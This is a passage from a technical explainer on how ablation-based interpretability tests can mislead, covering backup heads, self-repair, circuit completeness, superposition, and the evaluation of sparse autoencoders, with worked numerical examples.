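| Drop after deleting "superb" | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after deleting "brilliant" | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after deleting both | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only "superb" kept | 1 | 0 |

Deleting both words has an effect of 1 for each classifier, but the effects of deleting each word alone add up to 0 for one and 2 for the other.

The same thing happens with a photograph of two dogs. A grey square over one dog leaves the other visible, so the probability of "dog" barely changes, and an occlusion map can be nearly blank. But anyone looking at the photograph can see the second dog and cover both.

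Nobody can identify duplicate parts of a language model just by looking at it. The parts can also react to one another, unlike words in a text, where deleting "superb" doesn't make "brilliant" more positive. Every later layer reads the residual stream, so a head that did little in the normal run may do more once an earlier head's output is missing.

### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in the indirect object circuit when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then selected the eight heads with the largest direct influence after the ablation. Only four of these closely resembled the ordinary name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the remaining two mostly copied the wrong name.

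*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the backups compensate when the name movers are removed. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs lowered the logit difference by another 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

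Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could train it to work when parts are missing. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

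McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts about facts. At the last token, they replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since replacing a layer's output should also disrupt the later layers.

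In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the top answer's logit, also reduced it less after an ablation. Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

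A small model from the same work shows how misleading this can be. Its output is $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the input and $x$ normally equals $u$. The function $f$ returns 0 when $x = u$ and returns $u$ otherwise. With $u = 5$, the normal output is $5 + 0$, and setting $x$ to zero gives $0 + 5$. The ablation has no total effect, although $x$ supplied the whole answer in the normal run.

McGrath and colleagues cite a related finding from vision research. In 2016, Veit and colleagues removed layers from image classifiers whose layers also add to a running sum. They found that the layers often didn't depend on one another and that the networks behaved like collections of shallower networks.

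### Where the repair comes from

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to general text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. They found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, but it varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

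Some of it involves no backup at all. Before the unembedding, a step called LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. With $S$ and $S'$ as the divisors before and after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

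If the correct token's logit is 15 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the rescaling adds about 0.3. A head that contributed 0.5 then appears to contribute only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda found that, for one head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens they examined when they resampled the head's output, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Across many layers, the rescaling offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider this figure only a rough guide.

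Other repair comes from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's effect. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, the pair contributes $0.3x$. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$, and the $0.7x$ difference counts as repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had one clear explanation.

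Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons gradually from their normal value, $\lambda = 1$, to their value on the opposite statement, $\lambda = -1$. The contribution of a later part $r$ was close to a straight line:

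$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\text{own}_r = 0$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, then $r$ lowers the verdict's margin by 1 in the intact model and has no effect at $\lambda = 0$, where the neurons no longer distinguish true from false. An ablation study would record this as a repair of 1, although $r$ had only stopped lowering the margin. Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes.

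If this holds generally, much of self-repair is a fixed property of the intact model rather than a response to the ablation. That is consistent with Gong and colleagues' measurements, in which the backups helped a little before the ablation and more after it. But apart from GPT-2, the evidence comes from a single task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts because they promote or suppress words related to truth. The straight line also fits only within the range of normal values.

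Backups and reduced opposition can occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The response of the backup heads grew, while other heads' suppression of the answer fell almost to zero.

Partial repair does limited harm to the search for a circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few parts matter far more than the rest, so those parts still stand out after losing much of their measured effect. Researchers are more likely to miss borderline parts, or parts used in narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete, as it is for the name movers.

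### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues responded to the backup heads with two further tests. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when only the circuit $C$ is intact, and let $M$ be the full model. Faithfulness compares $F(C)$ with $F(M)$. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both lose the same parts, so for every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

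$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. Minimality requires each part $v$ to matter in some situation. There must be a set $K$ of other parts in the circuit for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large.

Suppose a model has two identical subcircuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, either of which gives a logit difference of 4. With neither, the difference is 0. A circuit containing only $C_1$ is perfectly faithful. Removing $K = C_1$ from both the circuit and the model shows that the circuit is incomplete, because the circuit is now empty and scores 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 4. If the proposed circuit contains both subcircuits, removing one part of $C_1$ has no effect while $C_2$ is present. Once $K = C_2$ has been removed, removing that part lowers the score from 4 to 0, so the part passes the minimality test.

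GPT-2's circuit scored well when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads, such as the name movers. Wang and colleagues then built $K$ step by step to make the score as bad as possible, and found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, 87% of the full logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads with different roles and had no obvious interpretation. Checking every subset is infeasible because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets and each needs its own runs.

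A simpler circuit, without the backups and the heads that lower the right name's score, missed the full model's logit difference by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it would have scored better on faithfulness alone. Removing whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the step-by-step search found sets of heads whose removal made both circuits look about equally incomplete.

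Minimality is easier to satisfy because it requires only one favourable $K$. Every head passed, but some changed the logit difference by only about 1%.

Whether backups belong in the circuit is also debatable. In the example with two subcircuits, both run on every prompt, but a backup that does nothing until an ablation isn't part of how the model normally finds the answer. A complete circuit must still include it. Someone describing normal behaviour could reasonably leave the backup out, but someone who plans to disable the behaviour by removing the circuit needs to include it.

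*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the problem in terms of logic gates. An OR gate needs only one of its inputs, while an AND gate needs all of them. Damaging one input in a normal run therefore reveals the inputs of an AND gate but misses those of an OR gate. Restoring one input in a damaged run reveals the inputs of an OR gate but misses those of an AND gate. Gong and colleagues describe this work as using both methods to recover redundant paths that standard searches miss. In GPT-2's indirect object circuit, AND gates nearly always combined heads with different functions, while OR gates typically joined parts in nearby layers.

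### Parts that every task needs

A part can also be necessary without revealing anything about a particular task. A model with a broken first layer will fail at arithmetic, but also at everything else. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) therefore tests whether circuits are consistent across prompts and specific to a task, as well as necessary.

They studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and MLP and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts kept for at least half of its prompts. They repeated this with individual MLP neurons. They also compared two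 scoring methods: attribution patching with integrated gradients, and relevance patching, which replaces the gradients with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation.

Consistency is the average share of a prompt's own top parts that belong to the task's circuit. Necessity compares removing the circuit with removing random parts from outside it, matched in number and type:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random parts removed}) - \text{acc}(\text{circuit removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

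If accuracy is 90% normally, 65% without the random parts and 20% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit, minus the average drop after removing the other five tasks' circuits. Consistency is a median in the table, and the other figures are means:

| | Heads and MLPs, integrated gradients | Heads and MLPs, relevance patching | Neurons, integrated gradients | Neurons, relevance patching |
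|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, zero ablation | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, mean ablation | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap in points, zero ablation | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap in points, mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs were much the same across prompts, but removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were far more task-specific, but few neurons recurred across prompts.

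Li and Subramani found little difference between zero and mean ablation. For heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Zero ablation had ruined Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits, but they kept each circuit and ablated nearly everything else. Li and Subramani removed the circuit and left most of the model running, which probably kept the activations closer to normal.

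The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. With integrated gradients, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined heads and MLPs, while the circuits the two methods found for the same task shared only 23%. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts appeared in all six integrated-gradients circuits, and 14 of them were MLPs. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text.

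These overlaps may reflect real sharing, since general machinery can be useful across tasks. They also depend on the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLPs, and more than 20 of them typically rank in the top 10% for a prompt under integrated gradients. Circuits for different tasks therefore share most of their MLPs and can hardly differ much. Because so few MLPs are left outside such a circuit, a random set drawn from there can't match it exactly, so the necessity score for that model may be too high.

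The neuron circuit for the indirect object task was an exception, because removing it left accuracy on that task unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts had no effect on accuracy, but removing each prompt's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template and that the features selecting the name differ between prompts. So a low necessity score doesn't always indicate a backup, since the circuit may have left out what each prompt needed.

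### Remedies and their costs

The cheapest precaution is to test a circuit both ways, by keeping only the circuit and by removing only the circuit. If it is sufficient but not necessary, something outside can replace it. Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, did this for heads that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct uses to classify sentiment in Indonesian and four related languages. They compared each circuit, about 63 of 512 heads, with equally many random heads from outside it. The figures are percentages of the full model's accuracy under mean ablation:

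| | Accuracy left with only these heads | Accuracy lost without these heads |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian, circuit | 81.0% | 52.8% |
| Indonesian, random heads | 43.0% | 14.1% |
| Buginese, circuit | 102.6% | 17.4% |
| Buginese, random heads | 87.8% | 1.5% |

The random heads for Buginese look like a good circuit if they are judged only by how much accuracy they preserve. Nur'aini and colleagues suggest that redundancy or self-repair lets such heads preserve some accuracy. A model that performs poorly in Buginese would produce the same pattern, because its accuracy would already be close to chance. Either way, removing the heads distinguishes the circuit from the random set more clearly than keeping them does.

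Testing both ways can reveal that a backup exists but not where it is. Gong and colleagues look for it by removing a set $S$, such as the name movers, and ranking every other head $u$ by how much its own effect grows:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed after } S) - \mathcal{E}(u \text{ removed alone})$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much a removal changes the model's output. Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on single parts of the intact model can always distinguish a completely inactive backup from an irrelevant part. On GPT-2's indirect object task, their ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Adding the eight highest-ranked heads to a circuit without backups lowered its incompleteness, measured with the name movers removed, from 0.47 to 0.24.

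The ranking takes only two evaluations per candidate plus two shared ones, but the researcher has to know which set to remove first. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. In tests that also covered other mechanisms, the ranking's correlation with directly measured repair averaged only 0.12. A simpler ranking, by the size of each head's effect after the removal, lowered incompleteness further, to 0.18. But it did so by choosing heads that also mattered for unrelated text, so a circuit can pass one completeness test with the wrong parts.

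Shapley-style methods, which average a part's effect over every order of removal, need no such starting set. For the classifier that accepts either word, deleting "superb" has an effect of 0 if it is deleted first and 1 if it is deleted second, so its score is 1/2 instead of 0. For the classifier that needs both words, the effects are 1 and 0, which also average 1/2. The method gives credit to redundant parts, but its score no longer distinguishes them from indispensable ones.

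GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and more than $10^{43}$ possible sets of them, so researchers have to estimate a head's average effect across those sets from a sample. Gong and colleagues cite Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method that averages a neuron's effect over many sets of neurons. An exact Shapley average gives about half of its weight to runs in which more than half of the parts are already missing, and in those runs the model may be far from any state that a normal input produces.

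## Choosing the unit: pixels, words, neurons and learned features

The result of a deletion test can depend on the kind of unit deleted. Li and Subramani's circuits looked much the same for every task when made of attention heads and MLPs, but differed clearly between tasks when made of neurons.

Choosing a unit is fairly easy for inputs. One pixel rarely matters by itself, so researchers usually delete patches of an image, and in text they delete words or sentences. People can identify a patch or a word, but the thousands of numbers inside a layer have no such obvious grouping. The simplest candidate unit there is the neuron, a single number that the network computes by adding up weighted inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the total.

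### Single neurons in image classifiers

In an image classifier, researchers usually treat one filter, with its map of responses across the picture, as a neuron. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well such maps match concepts that people recognise. They assembled more than 60,000 images in which people had marked about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For each filter $k$, they took the area $M_k$ where its response was in its top 0.5% across all images, and compared it with the area $L_c$ that people had marked for concept $c$:

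$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{|M_k \cap L_c|}{|M_k \cup L_c|}$$

If the filter's area is 200 pixels, lamps cover 300 and the two overlap in 100, the score is 100/400, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04, a low threshold.

Bau and colleagues also rotated a layer's activations, which turns each filter into a random mixture of the original ones. A rotation loses no information, but afterwards the layer had detectors for far fewer distinct concepts. In that classifier, then, neurons were better units than random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found no such advantage in BERT, but their test was easier for a random direction to pass, because annotators could report any pattern they noticed, whereas Bau and colleagues had fixed the list of concepts in advance.

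A match with a concept shows what activates a filter, not whether the classifier relies on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by ablation. They measured how strongly a neuron prefers one category:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average response to its favourite category and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average response to all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. Morcos and colleagues switched neurons off and recorded the fall in accuracy. Highly selective neurons mattered no more than unselective ones, so a neuron that is easy to name isn't necessarily important.

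In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, published the same year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They confirmed that a neuron's selectivity hardly predicts how much removing it affects overall accuracy. But removing one neuron often seriously reduced accuracy on a few categories, and selectivity helped predict how much a neuron mattered for a particular category. With 1,000 equally common categories, losing all accuracy on one of them lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

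### Superposition

Neurons are poor units if each one responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in InceptionV1, the image classifier studied in *Zoom In*, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies small networks in which superposition produces polysemantic neurons.

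Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features, A, B and C, in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_A = (1, 0) \qquad d_B = (-0.5, 0.87) \qquad d_C = (-0.5, -0.87)$$

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. It treats negative readings as zero. When only A is active, the activation is $(1, 0)$, so A reads 1 and the other two read −0.5, which counts as zero. The table shows what happens to the reading of the active feature when a researcher sets one neuron to zero:

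| Active feature | Activation | Normal reading | Neuron 1 set to zero | Neuron 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Zeroing neuron 1 removes A completely but also weakens B and C by a quarter. Deleting a single neuron can't remove B alone. Zeroing neuron 2 is worse, because B and C then both produce the activation $(-0.5, 0)$ and the later layer can't distinguish them. If the model's output goes wrong on inputs with B, it may be because B is now weak or because C now appears to be present. Li and Janson distinguish these two kinds of damage as deletion and spoofing, but here the same ablation causes both. Averaging over all inputs would combine the damage to all three features into a single importance score for one neuron.

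This arrangement also creates a problem for the network. If A and B are active together, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the readout for each is only 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning few are active at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It takes an activation $x$ with $d$ numbers and computes a longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero. It then rebuilds the activation from that list:

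$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The $W$s are matrices of learned weights, the $b$s are learned constants, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets many entries to zero. Researchers call the entries of $z$ latents or features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training makes $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible while keeping few latents active.

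In the example, the ideal encoder multiplies the activation by the three directions and sets negative results to zero. When only A is active, $z = (1, 0, 0)$ and the reconstruction is exact. Deleting B's latent now does what the researcher wanted, since it removes B when B is active and does nothing otherwise. Removing everything along B's direction would instead change the activation for A from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.75, 0.43)$ and lower A's reading to 0.75, although B was never active. But the encoder still fails when A and B are active together, because it gives both latents a value of 0.5 and the reconstruction is only half as long as the original activation.

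After using SAEs on language models, researchers also applied them to vision models. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAE features include curve detectors for orientations missing among the neurons earlier researchers had catalogued.

Neurons are part of the model, while latents are part of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to approximate the model. If deleting a latent labelled "Paris" doesn't affect what the model writes about Paris, the label may be wrong, the SAE may have split the concept badly, or the model may not use the latent. Evaluating an explanation built on latents therefore also requires evaluating the SAE.

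### Scores for sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues collected many of these scores in a benchmark called SAEBench. Several use a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise a concept from a model's activations.

| Test | Procedure | What it inherits from deletion tests |
|---|---|---|
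| Reconstruction | Compare the rebuilt activation with the original | Nothing |
| Sparse probing | Train a probe to recognise a concept, such as a profession, from only a few latents | Nothing |
| Automatic labelling | One language model labels a latent from examples, and another uses the label to predict where the latent will be active | Nothing |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a probe on biased data in which, say, all doctors are men, ablate the latents linked to gender, and measure how much of the bias disappears | Ablation of the top-ranked latents |
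| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Ablate the latents that matter most to the probe for one concept, and compare the damage with the damage to probes for related concepts | Ablation of the top-ranked latents, with a check for side effects |
| RAVEL | Change latents so that the model predicts a different attribute for an entity, and check that related predictions stay the same | An intervention on the model, closer to patching than to deletion |

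SCR and TPP descend most directly from the deletion tests for images. A researcher ranks the latents, removes the top 10 or 500, and measures the change in probe accuracy. If ablating the latents for "nurse" lowered the nurse probe's accuracy by 35 points and the accuracy of probes for other professions by 5, the TPP score would be 0.30. However, researchers train these probes, and the language model may not use the information the probes rely on. RAVEL instead checks the model's own predictions.

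### An audit of the scores

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined whether SAEBench can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Sparse probing scores on a larger collection of 113 datasets varied by only 0.2% of their average, while TPP scores with 50 latents ablated varied by 23%. The average TPP score was 0.094, and scores from two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

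Chanin then tracked four SAEs of different designs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model. A sensible score should improve as an SAE learns, but SCR and TPP with 500 ablated latents both fell during training, so they would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. For two of the SAEs, SCR also fell at its standard setting of 10 latents.

Developers usually need to compare SAEs that are much more alike. For a harder test, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct activations from smaller parts of its dictionary, and the variants differed only in how many such parts training used. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants clearly enough to rule out chance. These were four measures of reconstruction, two versions of sparse probing on the larger collection, and one RAVEL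 score. For many others, including the standard versions of SCR and TPP, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. The rankings from different measures had an average correlation of 0.44 for the four different designs, but only 0.08 for the similar variants.

A stable score can still measure the wrong thing, so the audit also used artificial activations whose true features are known. Its test bed, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features, each a random direction. Most belong to small hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a more general one is. Each activation is the sum of a few of these directions at varying strengths, plus a constant. Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each on these activations and expected them to learn roughly the 4,096 most common features.

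To measure how well an SAE had succeeded, Chanin matched its latents one to one with the true directions and averaged the cosine similarities of the pairs. The table shows how closely each benchmark score's ranking of the SAEs agrees with this true ranking. Sparse probing used 1, 4 or 16 latents, while the ablation tests removed 10, 100 or 500:

| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
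|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, concepts that combine learned and unlearned features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| TPP, features the SAEs should have learned | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare for the SAEs to learn | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

The third row is a control and should be near zero. TPP tracked quality better on features the SAEs weren't expected to represent than on features they were expected to represent. SCR tracked quality fairly well when few latents were ablated, but as the number grew, it clearly tended to rank better SAEs below worse ones. Even with 10 ablated latents, it ranked a perfect SAE, which Chanin built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

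I suspect part of the problem is that ablating the same number of latents can delete different amounts in different SAEs. If a good SAE stores a concept in two latents, ablating the top 500 removes 498 that have little to do with it. A poor SAE may spread the concept over hundreds of latents, so more of the ones removed are related to it. Huang and Chan found a similar fault in soft sufficiency scores for words, which were higher for methods that kept more of the text.

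Sparse probing did best, but its scores hit a ceiling. With 16 latents, almost every SAE recognised single learned features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' true quality scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, and the evidence for that is strong because both failed on real activations as well as artificial ones. Their failure doesn't count against interventions in general, since one of the seven measures that separated the similar SAEs was a RAVEL score. The artificial results depend on the test bed. In other versions of the synthetic model, SCR's correlation with true quality at the standard setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. The test bed also assumes that activations are sums of a few features in superposition, which SAE researchers believe about language models but haven't established.

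### Comparison with simpler methods

SAEBench mostly compares SAEs with one another, so its best SAE could still be no better than using no SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Chanin's most reliable probing score uses a suite of 113 tasks based on this work.

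Kantamneni and colleagues took the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two answers. The other methods, such as logistic regression, used the original activations. To avoid choosing methods by their test results, they picked the best method for each task on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without.

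With plenty of training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected SAEs to help more when data were scarce, one answer was rare, or some labels were wrong, because using a few meaningful latents might prevent overfitting. SAEs made no meaningful difference in any of these conditions. When the test texts differed from the training texts, such as by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

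This is good evidence against using these SAEs as detectors, but weaker evidence about whether latents are good units for explanation. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so it can't add information, and a probe on the full activation can use whatever the reconstruction loses. A latent that doesn't improve detection of a concept could still help a researcher delete that concept cleanly.

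Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested units by turning them up instead of deleting them. If a latent represents coffee, making it the strongest latent should make the model write about coffee. On ten simple topics and four models, SAEs did worse than the logit lens, which uses the model's own unembedding to convert an activation into scores for words. The logit lens therefore needs no training. Interventions also tended to make the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt worked better. Bhalla and colleagues think wrong labels are a likely reason for the SAEs' poor results, so the problem may be partly the labels and not the directions.

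A direction may also have no single meaning to label. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such directions exist but doesn't show that SAEs often find them. Even so, testing a label at one strength can't guarantee that it holds at another.

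### Feature sensitivity

Reading the texts that activate a latent can show what they have in common, but not whether the latent also responds to other texts of the same kind. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define sensitivity as the probability that a latent is active on texts similar to those that activate it.

They collected 15 activating texts for each latent and asked a language model to write ten more like them. The model didn't see a label, because a bad label would have produced bad texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. If a latent seems to represent watermelons and activates on seven of ten new sentences about watermelons, its sensitivity is 0.7.

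Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 latents from a million-latent SAE and kept 2,061 after dropping rare latents and those that often failed to respond even to shortened versions of their own examples. Of the latents they kept, 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of these had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Poor quality in the generated texts didn't explain the low sensitivity. Human judges who didn't know where the texts came from rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the latents as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate them.

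Tian and colleagues say that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity, although 82 of 1,347 is only about 6%. The true share could be higher, because filtering removed most of the latents, including all the rare ones. One known cause of poor sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general latent such as "maths" does not activate when a more specific one such as "algebra" does.

Low sensitivity can make deletion tests misleading. If a latent for harmful requests responds to only half of them, ablating it has no effect on the other half. The researcher may conclude that the model hardly uses the concept, when the SAE has captured only part of it.

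Wider SAEs, which have more latents, were less sensitive on average in seven SAE variants. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, looked for the cause in TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring latents for each activation. They varied width and $k$ separately on GPT-2 and measured how often a latent stayed active when someone reworded the text without changing its meaning. These are the averages for rare latents, meaning those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations:

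| What varied | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents kept, $k$ = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width, 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 latents | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Width made little difference, but sensitivity fell steadily as $k$ increased. A larger $k$ admits latents that are only just above the cutoff, and small changes in wording can push them below it. When the text was reworded, 94.1% of the latents closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. Reconstruction improved over the same range, with the error in the widest SAEs falling from 1.35 to 0.89, so choosing an SAE by reconstruction alone would favour the one whose rare latents are least reliable. Width may still matter in the much larger SAEs that Tian and colleagues studied, which mostly select latents in other ways.

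### The return to neurons

SAEs are worth this trouble only if neurons are unusable. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that most neurons are understandable after all. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote *Zoom In*, whose car circuit helped establish the idea of superposition. In that circuit, the network seemed to store a car feature among neurons for dogs. Cammarata now considers this a misreading, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons.

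Another explanation, from Cammarata, is that the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's last layers came from faults in the network's design and weak tools for studying it. With ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Smaller versions of the network had broader neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things.

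For language models, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, roughly 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The new figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata calls the essay reporting them a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on how weak activations are weighted and what counts as one job.

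Counting poles also makes superposition harder to see. In the example with three features, neuron 1 is positive only for A and negative for B or C, while neuron 2 is positive only for B and negative only for C. Three of the four poles therefore respond to exactly one feature, even though the layer stores three features in two neurons. With many more features than neurons, the poles would overlap much more, so a figure of 90% is still evidence against heavy mixing. But a pole that responds to only one feature may not carry all of that feature. Deleting the positive pole of neuron 2 lowers B's reading to 0.25, and that remainder comes from neuron 1.

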